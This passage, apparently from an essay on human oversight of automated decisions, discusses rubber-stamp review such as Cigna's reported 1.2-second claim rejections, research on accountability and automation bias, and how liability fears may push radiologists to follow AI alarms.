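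Review can also become a formality when an organisation processes cases too quickly. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the American health insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 payment requests in two months with help from an algorithm, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the report's account of the system. Nobody can read a patient's file in 1.2 seconds, so at that speed a duty to review each case would add little more than a doctor's name to the decision.

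### Liability

Holding people accountable can make them check more. In *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick told students in a flight simulation that they would have to justify their performance. Those accountable for their accuracy or their overall performance made fewer errors of omission and commission. The benefit depended on what people were accountable for, so an employer who mainly rewards speed shouldn't expect the same result.

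The result was less clear among professionals. In an earlier study of airline pilots, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that telling pilots they were accountable made no significant difference. Pilots who already felt responsible for how they used the automation checked it more and made fewer errors. They may have been more conscientious to begin with, so the study doesn't show that employers can create that sense of responsibility by adding a rule.

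Liability can also encourage people to follow the AI. Bernstein and colleagues (2025) asked mock jurors to judge a radiologist who had missed an abnormality. Jurors were more likely to side with the patient if an AI system had detected it than if the AI had missed it too. Radiologists who fear a lawsuit may therefore order unnecessary tests after an AI alarm they doubt. Lawyers don't face the same pressure with citations, because no court will punish them for leaving out a case they couldn't find.
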